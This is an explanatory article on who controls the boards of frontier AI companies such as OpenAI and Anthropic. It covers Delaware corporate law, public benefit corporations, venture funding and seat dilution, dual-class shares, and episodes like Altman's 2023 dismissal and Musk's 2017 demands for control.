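# Board Control at AI Companies: Seats, Pressure on Chief Executives, and Attempts to Remove Them

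## What a company board controls and who elects it

A company's board of directors has legal authority over the company, including the power to hire and dismiss its chief executive. At companies that build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models), such as OpenAI and Anthropic, that authority extends to how fast the company develops its systems and whether it releases them. A board with this authority may still be unable to enforce its decisions. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, but four days later he was returning and most of the directors behind the dismissal were leaving. WilmerHale, the law firm that reviewed the episode, found that the board had acted within its "broad discretion" and had not expected to destabilise the company, according to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024.

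### The chain of authority

Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are Delaware corporations, so Delaware's General Corporation Law sets their default rules. Shareholders, or another body named in the founding documents, elect the directors. The directors appoint the chief executive, who runs the company day to day. Section 141(a), in the Delaware Code's *Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers*, puts the company's business under the direction of the board unless the statute or the certificate of incorporation provides otherwise. The certificate is the public founding document that creates the company's classes of shares and sets out which class elects which directors.

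Shareholders cannot hire or fire a chief executive directly, even with a majority. *Removing Directors in Private Companies by Written Consent?* (Stark and Giovannelli, 2018) describes an attempt at TradingScreen, a company with venture capital backing. Its founder, Philippe Buhannic, and a relative declared the chief executive, Pierre Schroeder, removed, relying on the written consent of holders of most of the common stock (the class that founders and employees usually hold). The Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's business court, held in 2018 that the removal had no effect because only the board could hire and fire officers. A majority shareholder who wants a new chief executive therefore has to install new directors first and then rely on them to act. Stark and Giovannelli advise investors who want a more direct say to negotiate a veto over the appointment and put it in the certificate,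 where section 141(a) allows exceptions to the board's authority.

Some decisions need both a board vote and a shareholder vote. The rules come mainly from the Delaware Code's *Subchapter VIII. Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation*, *Subchapter IX. Merger, Consolidation or Conversion* and *Subchapter X. Sale of Assets, Dissolution and Winding Up*. The table gives the default rules, some of which a company can change in its certificate or bylaws (its internal rules).

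| Decision | Board | Shareholders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Appoint or dismiss the chief executive | Majority vote | No vote |
| Amend the certificate | Must propose the change | Majority of the voting shares, plus a majority of any class whose rights the change would harm |
| Merge with another company | Must approve the agreement first | Majority of the voting shares, with exceptions for some small or internal mergers |
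| Sell substantially all the assets | Must approve the terms | Majority of the voting shares |
| Dissolve the company | Must propose it, unless every voting shareholder consents in writing | Majority of the voting shares |
| Remove a director | No vote | Majority of the shares entitled to vote in director elections |

For an amendment or a merger the board moves first, so shareholders can block one but cannot start one.

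The table has no row for the chief executive's own powers because the statute doesn't list any. Under section 142, officers have whatever duties the bylaws or a board resolution assign to them. Boards usually delegate hiring, products, prices, the research agenda, and nearly everything else short of the largest transactions. At OpenAI, the delegated powers include the release of new models. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that an internal group at OpenAI assesses the risks and recommends safeguards, but the chief executive or a designated alternate decides whether a model is safe enough to release. A board can ordinarily vote by majority to take back any power it has delegated.

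By default, a quorum is more than half of the seats, and a majority of the directors present carries the vote. On a seven-seat board, three directors can therefore bind the company if only four attend. To act without a meeting, every director must consent in writing. A board that wants to dismiss a chief executive who is also a director will in practice have to meet, because the chief executive is unlikely to consent.

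### How directors gain and lose their seats

Shareholders elect directors at an annual meeting. The Delaware Code's *Subchapter VII. Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice* gives each share one vote unless the certificate of incorporation provides otherwise. The default rule is a plurality, so the candidates with the most votes win even without a majority. When there is only one candidate for each seat, a single vote is enough. Directors serve one-year terms, as the Court of Chancery noted in *Roven v. Cotter* (1988), unless the company has a classified board. A classified board is divided into two or three groups of directors, and only one group is up for election each year.

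Section 141(k) lets the holders of a majority of the voting shares remove any director, or the whole board, without giving a reason or waiting for the annual meeting. There are two main exceptions. At a company with a classified board, shareholders can remove directors only for cause, such as serious misconduct, unless the certificate provides otherwise. At a company with cumulative voting, where shareholders may cast all their votes for one candidate, a minority large enough to elect a director can usually also block that director's removal without cause.

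Directors cannot remove one another. In *Kurtz v. Holbrook* (2010), the Court of Chancery reaffirmed this rule and struck down a proposed bylaw that would have shrunk the board, according to an article on the legal news site Mondaq. The court can remove a director, but only after a felony conviction or a judgment for disloyalty connected with the director's duties. So a chief executive who also sits on the board can lose the job and remain a director, unless an agreement ties the seat to the job.

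A company's certificate of incorporation can reserve board seats for one class of stock, which changes how those directors are elected and removed. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, describes the seven seats under the certificate Anthropic had before its stock market listing in November 2026. Common shareholders elected two directors. Holders of voting preferred stock, which companies sell to investors with extra rights attached, elected one. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees without a financial stake, elected the other four through a single special share.

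Under section 141(k), when a class elects a director, only that class can remove the director without cause. An investor who had bought every other share in Anthropic would still have been unable to remove the trust's four directors without cause. By default, the remaining directors elected by a class fill that class's empty seats. The class must also consent to any amendment that harms it, including one that would abolish its right to elect directors. Mergers are a weak point because a merger agreement can rewrite the certificate, and the merger statute requires only a majority of the voting shares taken together. A class that wants full protection therefore needs the certificate to give it a separate vote on mergers.

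Counting seats can also mislead, because a certificate may give some directors more votes than others. According to loops, Anthropic's certificate let the chief executive break ties. One of the trust's four seats was vacant in October 2026, which left six directors, who could split three to three.

### Fiduciary duty and independence

Every director owes the corporation a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act with care and loyalty, and is not a delegate of whoever chose them. The State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* explains that courts expect loyal directors to act in good faith for the corporation and its shareholders and not use the position for personal gain. Care means making informed decisions, which includes critically reading the relevant material. Courts step in over a lack of care only when it amounts to gross negligence, a drastic departure from what a careful director would do.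 A company can use its certificate to free directors from paying damages for careless decisions, but not for disloyal ones.

Delaware's courts have built the business judgment rule around these duties. Under the rule, a judge will not second-guess a board's decision, even one that turns out badly, if most of the directors have no conflict of interest and act in good faith and with due care. According to the State of Delaware, the rule covers decisions to hire and fire executives. A dismissed chief executive may have a claim for severance pay under an employment contract but will rarely persuade a court that the board chose wrongly.

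If a majority of the board does have a conflict, the directors can lose the protection and generally have to prove that the transaction was entirely fair to the company. This is why independence matters. A director is independent if the board judges, under a stated test, that the director has no material tie to the company's management. Stock exchanges have their own tests. Delaware's statute uses the related idea of a "disinterested" director, which applies to one transaction at a time. The director must not be a party to the deal, stand to gain materially from it, or have a material relationship with anyone who does. At a listed company, a director who meets the exchange's criteria is strongly presumed to be disinterested, and a challenger needs specific and substantial facts to overcome that presumption.

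These tests cover less than the everyday meaning of "independent." Under section 144, the fact that an interested investor nominated or voted for a director is not by itself evidence of a conflict. A director can pass every test and still be unwilling to oppose a persuasive chief executive.

### Ordinary corporations, public benefit corporations and nonprofits

The duties above apply to directors of an ordinary corporation, who work for the company and its shareholders. Shareholders often enforce these duties through a derivative suit, in which a shareholder sues the directors on the company's behalf. According to the law textbook site Open Casebook, Delaware sets no minimum holding for such suits at an ordinary corporation, so a shareholder with a single share can sue if they meet the other conditions.

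Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are public benefit corporations (PBCs). A PBC is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its listing, describes the company's public benefit as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity in the long term.

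The balancing duty is easy to satisfy. Under section 365 of the Delaware Code's *Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations*, a director's decision meets the duty if the director was informed and disinterested and the choice was not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve." The public benefit form therefore allows a board to be cautious but does little to require it. Directors who delay a profitable model for safety reasons have a good defence against shareholders who wanted the money, and directors who rush the same model to market have much the same defence against shareholders who wanted caution.

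Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance. Under Section 365, directors owe no duty because of the public benefit to the people it is meant to help. The shareholders who sue must own, individually or together, at least 2% of the company's shares. If the company is listed on a stock exchange, the threshold is the lesser of 2% or $2 million worth of shares.

Listing greatly reduced the stake an investor needs to sue Anthropic. The company raised money in May 2026 at a valuation that Anthropic (2026) puts at $965 billion, which made a 2% holding worth about $19 billion, more than all but a few investors could have assembled. Anthropic (2026) then priced its public offering at $83 a share. At that price a $2 million holding is roughly 24,100 shares, which a small fund could afford. The people who can sue are still investors, though, and most of them hold the shares to make money. They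 can at least see what the company claims to have achieved, since a PBC must report to its shareholders every two years on its progress towards the public benefit. It need not make the report public unless its certificate or bylaws require that.

A nonprofit has no shareholders, and its directors owe their loyalty to the organisation and its charitable purpose. Some nonprofits have members who elect the board. Others have no voting members, so the directors choose their own successors. By default, the board of a nonprofit without voting members can amend the certificate or dissolve the organisation by majority vote. The governing documents can also let directors remove one another, which the directors of a stock corporation cannot do. OpenAI's nonprofit board removed Altman and its chairman, Greg Brockman, as directors in November 2023.

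A nonprofit has no shareholders who can sue its board, so the main outside enforcer is the state attorney general, who acts for the public. In Delaware, for example, anyone who asks the Court of Chancery to appoint a custodian for a deadlocked charitable corporation must send the attorney general a copy of the request within a week. An attorney general can also negotiate how a nonprofit's control is structured. Stokel-Walker describes a memorandum with California's attorney general, made when OpenAI restructured in 2025, which established that the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation keeps the power to appoint and remove every director of the commercial company. If an attorney general decides not to act, members of the public generally cannot bring the case instead.

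OpenAI combines a nonprofit with a public benefit corporation (PBC). The nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, has a public mission and owns 26% of the PBC. Shareholders need 2% to sue over the directors' duty to balance profit with the interests of the public, so the Foundation could enforce that duty in court. It would have little need to sue, though, because it can replace the directors.

### Why control matters beyond the shareholders

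If a frontier model helps someone attack a power grid or build a biological weapon, most of the victims will own no shares in the company that released it, so they will have had no vote on its directors. The PBC statute also gives them no claim over how those directors weighed their safety. Governments can intervene from outside, but if the chief executive has decided to release the model, the board may be the last body inside the company able to stop it.

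Whether a board would get the chance to stop a release depends on arrangements that the law leaves to each company. At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee of the Foundation's board can halt a release even when the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Anthropic's position is less clear. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit mandate in the prospectus to defer to the board on such a decision. Section 141(a) would still let Anthropic's directors intervene, but they would have to know there was a reason to.

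Directors depend heavily on the chief executive for the information they need to supervise him or her. They have a legal right to inspect the company's records, and section 141(e) protects them when they rely in good faith on what its officers report. Neither helps much if a chief executive leaves out an important fact and no director thinks to look for it. OpenAI's board gave this kind of reason for removing Altman in 2023, when it announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Outsiders have even less information. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is "really hard to know how well a company is governed," because the law requires companies to disclose so little about it.

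## How a funding round changes board seats and votes

A company's founders usually start with all its shares and all its board seats. They give up some of both when they raise money from venture capital funds, which buy stakes in young private companies and aim to sell them later at a profit. The price per share determines how much of the company the investors own. Founders and investors negotiate board seats separately, so founders can lose control of the board while still owning most of the company.

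### From term sheet to new board

American lawyers commonly work from the *Model Legal Documents*, free templates from the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA). A round starts with a term sheet, a summary of the price and the rights the investors will receive. NVCA's *Term Sheet for Series A Preferred Stock Financing* (2020) binds the company only to confidentiality and to a period in which it will not seek other offers. The other terms become binding only in the full contracts. Even so, the law firm Gesmer says the leverage lies in the term sheet, because the two sides settle the main control terms there before customising the contracts. A "non-binding" term sheet can also create obligations. In *SIGA v. PharmAthene* (2013), Delaware's Supreme Court enforced a promise to negotiate in good faith along the lines of a term sheet marked "Non Binding Terms" on every page.

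The share price depends on the pre-money valuation, which is the value the two sides put on the company before the new money arrives. The fraction sold is the investment divided by the sum of the pre-money valuation and the investment. In an invented example, a company's two founders own 4 million shares each, and an investor offers $4 million at a pre-money valuation of $16 million, or $2 a share. The investor receives 2 million new shares, which is 20% of the new total of 10 million. The founders "sell 20%" in the sense that they keep their 8 million shares, but those shares now make up 80% of the company instead of all of it.

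The new shares are preferred stock. If someone buys the company, preferred holders typically get their money back before common shareholders receive anything. They can also convert their shares into common stock, at first one for one. In most shareholder votes, each preferred share carries as many votes as the common shares it would convert into. Preferred holders also elect one or more directors on their own.

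The company has to amend its certificate of incorporation to create the new class. In a first round the founders hold the votes, so they approve the terms that will later bind them. A company can avoid this step in later rounds if its certificate allows "blank check" preferred stock, which lets the board create a new series of preferred stock itself. NVCA's *Certificate of Incorporation* describes this option.

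The certificate specifies which class of shares elects each director but usually doesn't name the person. Shareholders settle that in a separate contract, the voting agreement. Under NVCA's *Voting Agreement* (2025), they promise to vote all their shares for the people designated by particular investors, founders or directors. When the deal closes, the investors pay, the company issues the shares and the new board takes office.

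### Who fills each seat

The sample board in the NVCA term sheet has one director for the lead investor (the fund that negotiates for the group), one for the other investors, one for the common shareholders, the chief executive, and one or more outsiders approved by the other directors. The table shows how the main kinds of seat work under the NVCA voting agreement, a template that companies adapt to each deal.

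| Seat | Who chooses the director | How the seat can change hands |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lead investor's seat | The named investor | The investor's holding falls below an agreed minimum |
| Common seat | Founders and other large common shareholders who still work for the company | Those shareholders choose someone else, or leave |
| Chief executive's seat | The board, when it appoints a chief executive | The board appoints a new one |
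| Mutual seat | The other directors, by agreement | A majority of the other directors asks for a removal |

The chief executive's seat belongs to whoever holds the job. When the board dismisses a chief executive, the agreement requires every shareholder, including the person dismissed, to vote promptly to remove that person from the board and elect the successor. A founder in this seat therefore keeps it only as long as a majority of the board wants him or her as chief executive.

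Naming a particular founder to the common seat has risks for both sides. NVCA points out that the founder may own enough shares to stay as long as he or she likes. But if the founder must remain employed to keep the seat, a majority of the board may be able to take it away by firing the founder. A founder who leaves also loses any say over who fills the common seat, even if he or she keeps every share.

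Investors can also lose seats. Under a "pay-to-play" clause, an investor that declines to buy its portion of a later round has some or all of its preferred stock converted into common stock, and it can also lose its right to a board seat. In October 2025, the NVCA revised its templates to extend the idea to rounds that investors pay for in instalments, a change it announced as "mechanics for tranched financings" (NVCA, 2025). According to Foley's *Breaking Down the October 2, 2025 NVCA Updates*, optional wording now converts the shares of an investor that fails to pay an instalment, which removes the protective rights attached to shares it had already bought.

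### Share dilution and seat dilution

Share dilution is the fall in a holder's percentage of a company when the company issues new shares. If a holder has a stake *s* and the company sells a fraction *f* of itself, the stake becomes:

*s* × (1 − *f*)

Each funding round multiplies the founders' stake by the fraction they keep. If the founders in the example sell 20%, 20% and 15% in three successive rounds, they keep 0.80 × 0.80 × 0.85, or 54.4%, of their original stake.

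Seat dilution is the fall in a group's fraction of the board when the board grows or a seat passes to someone else. If a group holds *k* of *n* seats and *m* new seats go to others, its fraction falls from *k*/*n* to:

*k* / (*n* + *m*)

Suppose the first round leaves a board of two founders and one investor, and the second adds another investor and an independent director. The founders go from two seats out of three to two out of five.

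| After | Fraction sold | Founders' shares | Board | Founders' seats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Founding | None | 100% | 2 founders | 2 of 2 |
| Round 1 | 20% | 80% | 2 founders, 1 investor | 2 of 3 |
| Round 2 | 20% | 64% | 2 founders, 2 investors, 1 independent | 2 of 5 |
| Round 3 | 15% | 54.4% | Unchanged | 2 of 5 |
| Round 4 | 10% | 49.0% | Unchanged | 2 of 5 |

The founders lose their board majority in the second round, when they still own 64% of the company. In the third round, their stake falls by another 9.6 percentage points, but they lose no seats.

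Founders can lose a majority of seats sooner than a majority of shares because boards are small. A group with *k* of *n* seats keeps its majority after *m* seats go to others only if *k* is more than half of *n* + *m*, so *m* must be less than 2*k* − *n*. For two founders on a three-seat board, 2*k* − *n* is 1. One new seat in other hands would have left them with a tie, and the two added in the second round left them in the minority. If they had secured one of those two seats, they would have kept the board by three votes to two. By comparison, founders who start with all the shares and sell 20% of the company in each round still have 51.2% after three rounds.

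Founders' stakes often shrink faster than the basic formula implies. Investors commonly ask the company to set aside shares for future employees and to count them in the pre-money valuation, which dilutes only the existing owners. If those shares make up a fraction *p* of the enlarged company, the founders' stake becomes *s* × (1 − *f* − *p*). With 10% set aside, the first round would have left them with 70% instead of 80%.

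A round at a lower price than the last one dilutes them further, because earlier investors usually have anti-dilution protection. The NVCA term sheet lowers the price at which their preferred stock converts into common stock, using this formula:

new conversion price = old conversion price × (*A* + *B*) / (*A* + *C*)

Here *A* is the number of shares before the round, *B* is the number the new investors would have received for their money at the old conversion price, and *C* is the number the company issues. Suppose the second-round investors paid $8 a share and the third round sold 15% of the company, as before, but at $4 a share. *A* is 12.5 million, *B* about 1.1 million and *C* about 2.2 million. The conversion price drops from $8 to $7.40, so each second-round share converts into about 1.08 common shares, and the founders own about 53.7% of the company instead of the 54.4% they would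 own without the adjustment.

The founders' majority of the shares matters only if they can use it to fill the fifth board seat. The NVCA voting agreement is modeled on an arrangement in which the common and preferred classes each elect their own directors, and all the shares voting together elect the rest. With 54.4% of the votes, the founders could give the independent's seat to an ally and retake the board, but the voting agreement prevents this by requiring them to vote for someone the other directors accept. After a fourth round of 10%, they hold 49.0%, so the other shareholders could outvote them even if the agreement lapsed. Founders with super-voting shares, which carry extra votes, could sell far more before losing their majority of the votes.

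### Vetoes and forced sales

Investors without a board majority can still constrain founders through protective provisions, which forbid certain company actions unless a named class of investors consents. In the NVCA term sheet, these actions include selling or dissolving the company, amending the certificate of incorporation, issuing stock that ranks equal to or above the investors' own, paying dividends, borrowing beyond a set limit, and changing the number of directors or the votes each director has.

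In the example, the founders hold 80% of the shares and two of the three board seats after the first round. If they find a new investor willing to let them keep control of the board, they can approve the deal by two votes to one, but the first investor can still block it because the new investor's preferred stock would rank equal to its own. The first investor can also stop the founders from adding a third founder to the board, or from borrowing heavily to avoid needing new investors. If the company is running short of cash, the first investor can withhold consent until the founders accept a round that puts them in the minority.

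The NVCA term sheet also includes an optional list of decisions that require the vote of at least one director elected by the preferred holders. The list covers hiring, dismissing and paying executives, entering a new line of business, licensing important technology outside the ordinary course of business, and forming large strategic partnerships. An investor with one of three board seats could use this right to protect a chief executive whom both founders wanted to dismiss. At an AI developer, it could also give one director a veto over a major licence for a model.

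These lists tend to lengthen with each round, according to Built In's *Founders' Cheatsheet*, and companies sometimes divide them among series of preferred stock so that one group of investors has its own veto. Founders can negotiate to exempt actions the board has approved, limit a veto to changes that would harm the preferred stock, or set a minimum dollar value.

However, a veto cannot start a sale or replace a chief executive, so *Board Dynamics Over the Startup Life Cycle* (Ewens and Malenko, 2025) treats board seats as the stronger form of control. It cites research on startup sales, which found that when venture capitalists did not control the board, common shareholders were more likely to be paid before the investors had recovered the full amount they were entitled to receive first. The investors had to offer other directors something in return for their votes.

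Drag-along rights oblige shareholders to vote for a sale once certain groups have approved it. NVCA explains that, because many buyers insist on a high percentage of the vote, these rights are usually meant to stop small shareholders from holding up a deal that most have accepted, not to let investors force a sale by themselves.

The founders' power to block a merger depends on whose approval triggers the obligation. The templates offer several combinations of the preferred holders, the board, and the common shareholders who still work for the company. If that last group must approve, the founders in the example can refuse. If only the preferred holders and the board must approve, the two investors and the independent can carry the board vote three to two, and the founders must then vote their 54.4% in favour of the merger.

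### Seats that change hands between rounds

Control can also shift when a director leaves, even if nobody buys shares. If the independent director in the example resigns, the board is split between two founders and two investors, and neither side can pass a motion alone. The remaining four have to agree on a replacement, and the side that gains from the deadlock has little reason to hurry. A founder who is chief executive usually gains, because dismissal takes a majority. If an investor's director leaves, the founders hold two of the four occupied seats and can't be outvoted until the investor names a successor. If a founder leaves, the investors gain the same advantage.

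NVCA's standard wording allows only the people who chose a director to fill the vacancy, although NVCA suggests letting the remaining directors from the same class do so for flexibility. The rules for seats that belong to no single class have been less clear. NVCA has since added an "At-Large Directors" category to its template certificate to clarify how companies fill those seats, according to Baker Donelson's *NVCA Revises Model Forms Post Moelis Ruling*.

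Dismissing a chief executive can also change who holds a board seat. Suppose the investors and the independent director vote three to two to remove the founder who is chief executive. The chief executive's seat passes to the successor, and the founders drop from two seats to one without selling any shares. If the dismissed founder then leaves the company, and no other large common shareholder works there, the other founder alone decides who holds the remaining common seat.

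NVCA warns that a director who stops taking part, without resigning or being validly voted out, is still a director. The seat is not vacant, so the other directors cannot fill it, and any decision that needs every director's written consent will fail without that director's signature.

### How often founders lose control

The invented company follows a common path. Ewens and Malenko tracked the boards of 7,780 American startups that raised venture capital between 2002 and 2017. They combined a commercial database with Form D filings, the notices that companies send to the US securities regulator when they sell shares privately. They classified directors as executives, investors or independents, checking many by hand. They counted executives or investors as controlling a board if that group held more than half the seats, or exactly half while the other group held fewer. They described the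 other boards as having "shared control," which usually means that an independent can break a tie.

After the first round, executives controlled 48% of boards, investors controlled 20%, and control of the other 32% was shared. The median board after the second round had two executives, two investors and one independent director, the same as in the example. By the fourth round, investors controlled 62% of boards. When executives lost control of a board from one year to the next, control became shared in 71% of cases instead of passing straight to investors. When shared control ended, investors gained control in 85% of cases.

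Dilution of the founders' shares explains only part of this shift in control. Ewens and Malenko estimated the entrepreneur's remaining stake from the valuations that companies reported. Entrepreneurs with larger stakes were more likely to keep control of the board, but among companies with similar stakes, control still shifted towards investors in later rounds. The study's sample underrepresents California, where startups that raise money only within the state can avoid a Form D filing. Ewens and Malenko also treat all of a company's investors as one bloc.

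Independent directors seem to protect founders from investors as well as investors from founders. Ewens and Malenko identified the venture capitalists who had most often replaced chief executives at companies they had backed. When at least one of them took part in a company's first round, the board was 19% more likely to include an independent director. A tie-breaking independent director was less likely when an investor had previously backed a company led by the same founder or chief executive. Both findings fit the idea that founders and investors bring in a neutral vote when they expect to disagree.

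Founders who lose control of the board often go on to lose the chief executive job. Noam Wasserman, a business school professor who collected data on founders, reported in a Stanford talk that 52% had been replaced as chief executive by the time their companies had raised a third round. Boards, rather than founders, initiated 73% of replacements (Wasserman, 2012, *When Founders are Replaced*). Finishing a product and raising money, though signs of success, both made replacement more likely. Wasserman argues that a growing company comes to need skills its founder may lack, just as new investors gain the power to replace the founder.

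*The founder's dilemma* (Wasserman, 2008) describes founders as choosing between being "rich" and being "king." Lew Cirne, who founded the software company Wily Technology, gave investors three of its five board seats over two funding rounds. The board then replaced him with Richard Williams, who led the company to a $375 million sale. Cirne admitted that he could not have achieved the same result, but he regretted the early decisions that led to his replacement.

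Wasserman (2017), in *The Throne vs. the Kingdom*, tested the trade-off between founder control and company value with surveys of 6,130 American technology and life sciences startups. Each company scored one point if a founder was still chief executive and another if founders and other insiders held most of the board seats. Each point was associated with a pre-money valuation 17.1% to 22.0% lower. Some of the analysis compared the same company across surveys, which rules out fixed differences between companies as an explanation. The results do not prove that founder control lowers value, and Wasserman allows that causation may run the other way, because promising companies may attract the investors who ask for control.

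Founders seldom regain firm control even when their companies go public. Going public removes many of the investors' special rights, because their preferred stock normally converts into common stock. *Do Founders Control Start-Up Firms That Go Public?* (Broughman and Fried, 2020) started with 18,809 startups that first raised venture capital between 1990 and 2012. Of these, 1,961 had gone public by the end of 2012, and the study examined the filings of 652 chosen at random.

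A founder was chief executive at 41.2% of the 652 companies when they listed and at 21.2% three years later. Much of that fall came from companies that had been acquired or had otherwise left the market. Among those still listed, the later figure was 33.1%. Founders held 15.3% of board seats and 11.1% of the votes on average at listing, so the 54.4% held by the founders in the invented example is unusually high. Only 7.1% of the companies had a founder as chief executive and founders who together held at least 30% of the votes, the level that Broughman and Fried treated as strong control. Three years later, the share was 2.5%.

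### Why AI developers may differ

These findings come from much smaller companies. The 652 in Broughman and Fried's sample had raised an average of $94.1 million before going public, whereas frontier AI developers raise billions. Both this sample and Ewens and Malenko's predate OpenAI's commercial arm and Anthropic. Still, the research identifies two forces that should matter at companies of any size, and at an AI developer they have opposite effects.

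A greater need for money tends to give investors more control. Ewens and Malenko tested this using the 2006 launch of Amazon's cloud computing service, which let internet startups rent computers instead of buying them. They compared the kinds of business that benefited most with the rest, before and after the launch. In the businesses that benefited, executives' control of first-round boards rose by 6.7 percentage points, from a base of 36%, and investors' control fell by 7.3 points, from 29%. Training a frontier model requires enormous spending on computing before there is a product to sell, so on this evidence, investors in AI developers should be able to insist on more seats.

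Founders keep more control of their boards when investors compete to fund them. Executives controlled first-round boards 7 percentage points more often in industries where venture capitalists had the least bargaining power, measured by how large a stake their money bought, than in industries in the middle of the range. They controlled them 13 points less often than in the middle where venture capitalists had the most power. Investor control also fell as private capital became more plentiful, from 60% of second-round boards among startups first financed in 2003 to about 25% among those first financed in 2013.

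A sought-after AI developer can therefore raise a great deal of money and give up little ownership. If it raises $20 billion at a pre-money valuation of $480 billion, it sells a 4% stake. Founders who began with all the shares could go through 16 such rounds and still hold a majority, but only three rounds if they sold 20% each time. More generally, Ewens and Malenko argue that once a growing company is valuable enough, its investors may be satisfied with a large stake, without control of the board.

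The investors may also want different things. A venture capital fund mainly needs a profitable sale or stock market listing, and a board majority helps it get one. A cloud or chip company that invests in an AI developer may care more about keeping it as a customer, and may accept non-voting stock or the right to send an observer to board meetings. At some companies, a body other than the founders and investors also has a say over board seats, such as Anthropic's trust or OpenAI's nonprofit.

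## How founders keep control after selling shares

The founders of the hypothetical company lost their majority on the board in the second funding round and their majority of the shares in the fourth. Both losses depended on each share and each director having one vote. A certificate of incorporation can set different voting rules, and founders whom investors are eager to back can insist on them before accepting the investment.

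Companies now commonly go public with shares that carry unequal votes. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida. Of the companies that went public in the United States in 2025, 41% had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. Among technology companies, 15 of 31 did.

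### Three devices and their arithmetic

A company with super-voting shares typically has two classes of common stock with the same claim on its profits. Outside investors buy the class with one vote a share, and the founders keep the class with ten. If the founders own a fraction *x* of all the shares, and each of theirs has *v* votes, their fraction of the votes is:

*vx* / (*vx* + 1 − *x*)

If founders' shares carry *v* votes each and all other shares carry one, the founders have a majority of the votes as long as they own more than 1/(*v* + 1) of the company. With ten votes a share, that is one eleventh, or about 9.1%. With 100 votes a share, it is slightly less than 1%.

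After four rounds, the founders in the example owned 49.0% of their company. If their shares had carried ten votes each and everyone else's had carried one, they would have had 90.6% of the votes. The company could then have sold 10% of itself in each of fifteen more rounds, and the founders would have lost their voting majority only in the sixteenth.

A company can prevent even this slow dilution by issuing a single share whose votes it defines as a percentage of the total. Anthropic's Class F share, which belongs to a company owned by the co-founders, carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters, so an investor who bought every ordinary share would have only 49.9%. The special share's number of votes has to rise with every new issue to keep its percentage fixed. If the other shares have *N* votes between them, the special share needs *N* × 0.501/0.499, or about 1.004*N*.

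The table shows the founders' percentage of the votes as their stake shrinks. In the last column, they hold the special share as well as their ordinary shares.

| Founders' stake | Ten votes a share | 100 votes a share | Special share with 50.1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 87.0% | 98.5% | 70.1% |
| 20% | 71.4% | 96.2% | 60.1% |
| 9% | 49.7% | 90.8% | 54.6% |
| 1% | 9.2% | 50.3% | 50.6% |

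Even a founder who controls the share votes can lose the chief executive's job if the directors turn against them. Extra votes as a director guard against this. If the founder always has one more vote than all the other directors combined, they keep a majority however many directors join. On a board of five, the founder would have 5 of 9 votes. If investors added four seats, the founder would have 9 of 17.

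A fixed number of votes would give weaker protection. A founder with three votes on a three-seat board has a majority, 3 of 5 votes, but loses it if two more directors join and the total rises to 7. Either way, the extra votes last only while the founder is a director, so a founder who wants lasting control also needs enough shareholder votes to keep the seat, or a contract that protects it.

### Musk's demands at OpenAI in 2017

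OpenAI was still a nonprofit in 2017, when its leaders concluded that they would need billions of dollars for computing and began to plan a company that could raise the money. Elon Musk, then OpenAI's co-chair and a major funder, asked for most of the shares, the largest bloc on the board and the chief executive's job. OpenAI (2024) published emails and text messages from these negotiations while Musk was suing it. OpenAI chose the messages and wrote the headings as his opponent in the lawsuit, but the messages give both sides in their own words.

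Shivon Zilis, who acted as a go-between, told OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman that Musk "sounded fairly non-negotiable" about owning between 50% and 60% of the company. Musk wrote to another co-founder, Ilya Sutskever, that investors in the first round of preferred stock would appoint four directors and common shareholders would elect three, initially Sutskever, Brockman and Sam Altman. Musk expected to hold most of that preferred stock, and wrote that he "would unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly."

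Musk's control would shrink as later investors and independent directors joined the board. He aimed for 12 directors and thought the board would probably reach 16. His four seats would be 57% of a board of seven, 33% of a board of 12 and 25% of a board of 16, and he called 25% his minimum comfort level. He counted the three common directors as allies, for a total of 7 votes out of 16, and added that if everyone else opposed them, "we should probably lose." He also wrote that, in his experience, a single board vote was almost never decisive.

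Under the plan, whether Musk's control faded would have depended largely on whether he still wanted it to, a weakness he did not mention in his email. A new director could join only if all but one of the existing directors agreed, so any two of Musk's four appointees could have kept the board at seven, where the four had a majority. The same rule applied to removals, so two appointees could also have protected any director.

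Brockman and Sutskever raised a similar objection in an email to Musk on 20 September, titled "Honest Thoughts." They told him that the structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across most tasks). Musk had told them that he did not want that control, but they thought his conduct in the negotiation suggested otherwise. For example, he had said that he hated being a chief executive but needed the title so that everyone would know who was in charge. They feared that he would keep control as the technology advanced, whatever he intended in 2017.

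Musk had apparently argued that his colleagues' greatest power was their freedom to leave. Brockman and Sutskever replied that once the company was on track to build AGI, the company would matter far more than any individual in it. They also reminded Musk of his fear that Demis Hassabis, the head of rival lab DeepMind, might create an "AGI dictatorship." They shared that fear, and thought it was a reason not to create a structure in which Musk could become a dictator. They also blamed themselves for letting the prospect of valuable shares keep them from pressing the question of control.

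Nine minutes later Musk replied that the discussions were over and that he would stop funding OpenAI until Brockman and Sutskever committed to stay. According to OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out*, Zilis told them in early October that Musk wanted them to show their commitment to the nonprofit by giving him two more board seats. Musk resigned as co-chair in February 2018.

### Meta's outvoted shareholders

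Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, controls a majority of its votes through Class B shares, which carry ten votes each, while the Class A shares that the public buys carry one. All twelve directors stand for election every year, according to a copy of Meta's filing at Boardroom Alpha, but outside shareholders cannot unseat any director whom Zuckerberg supports.

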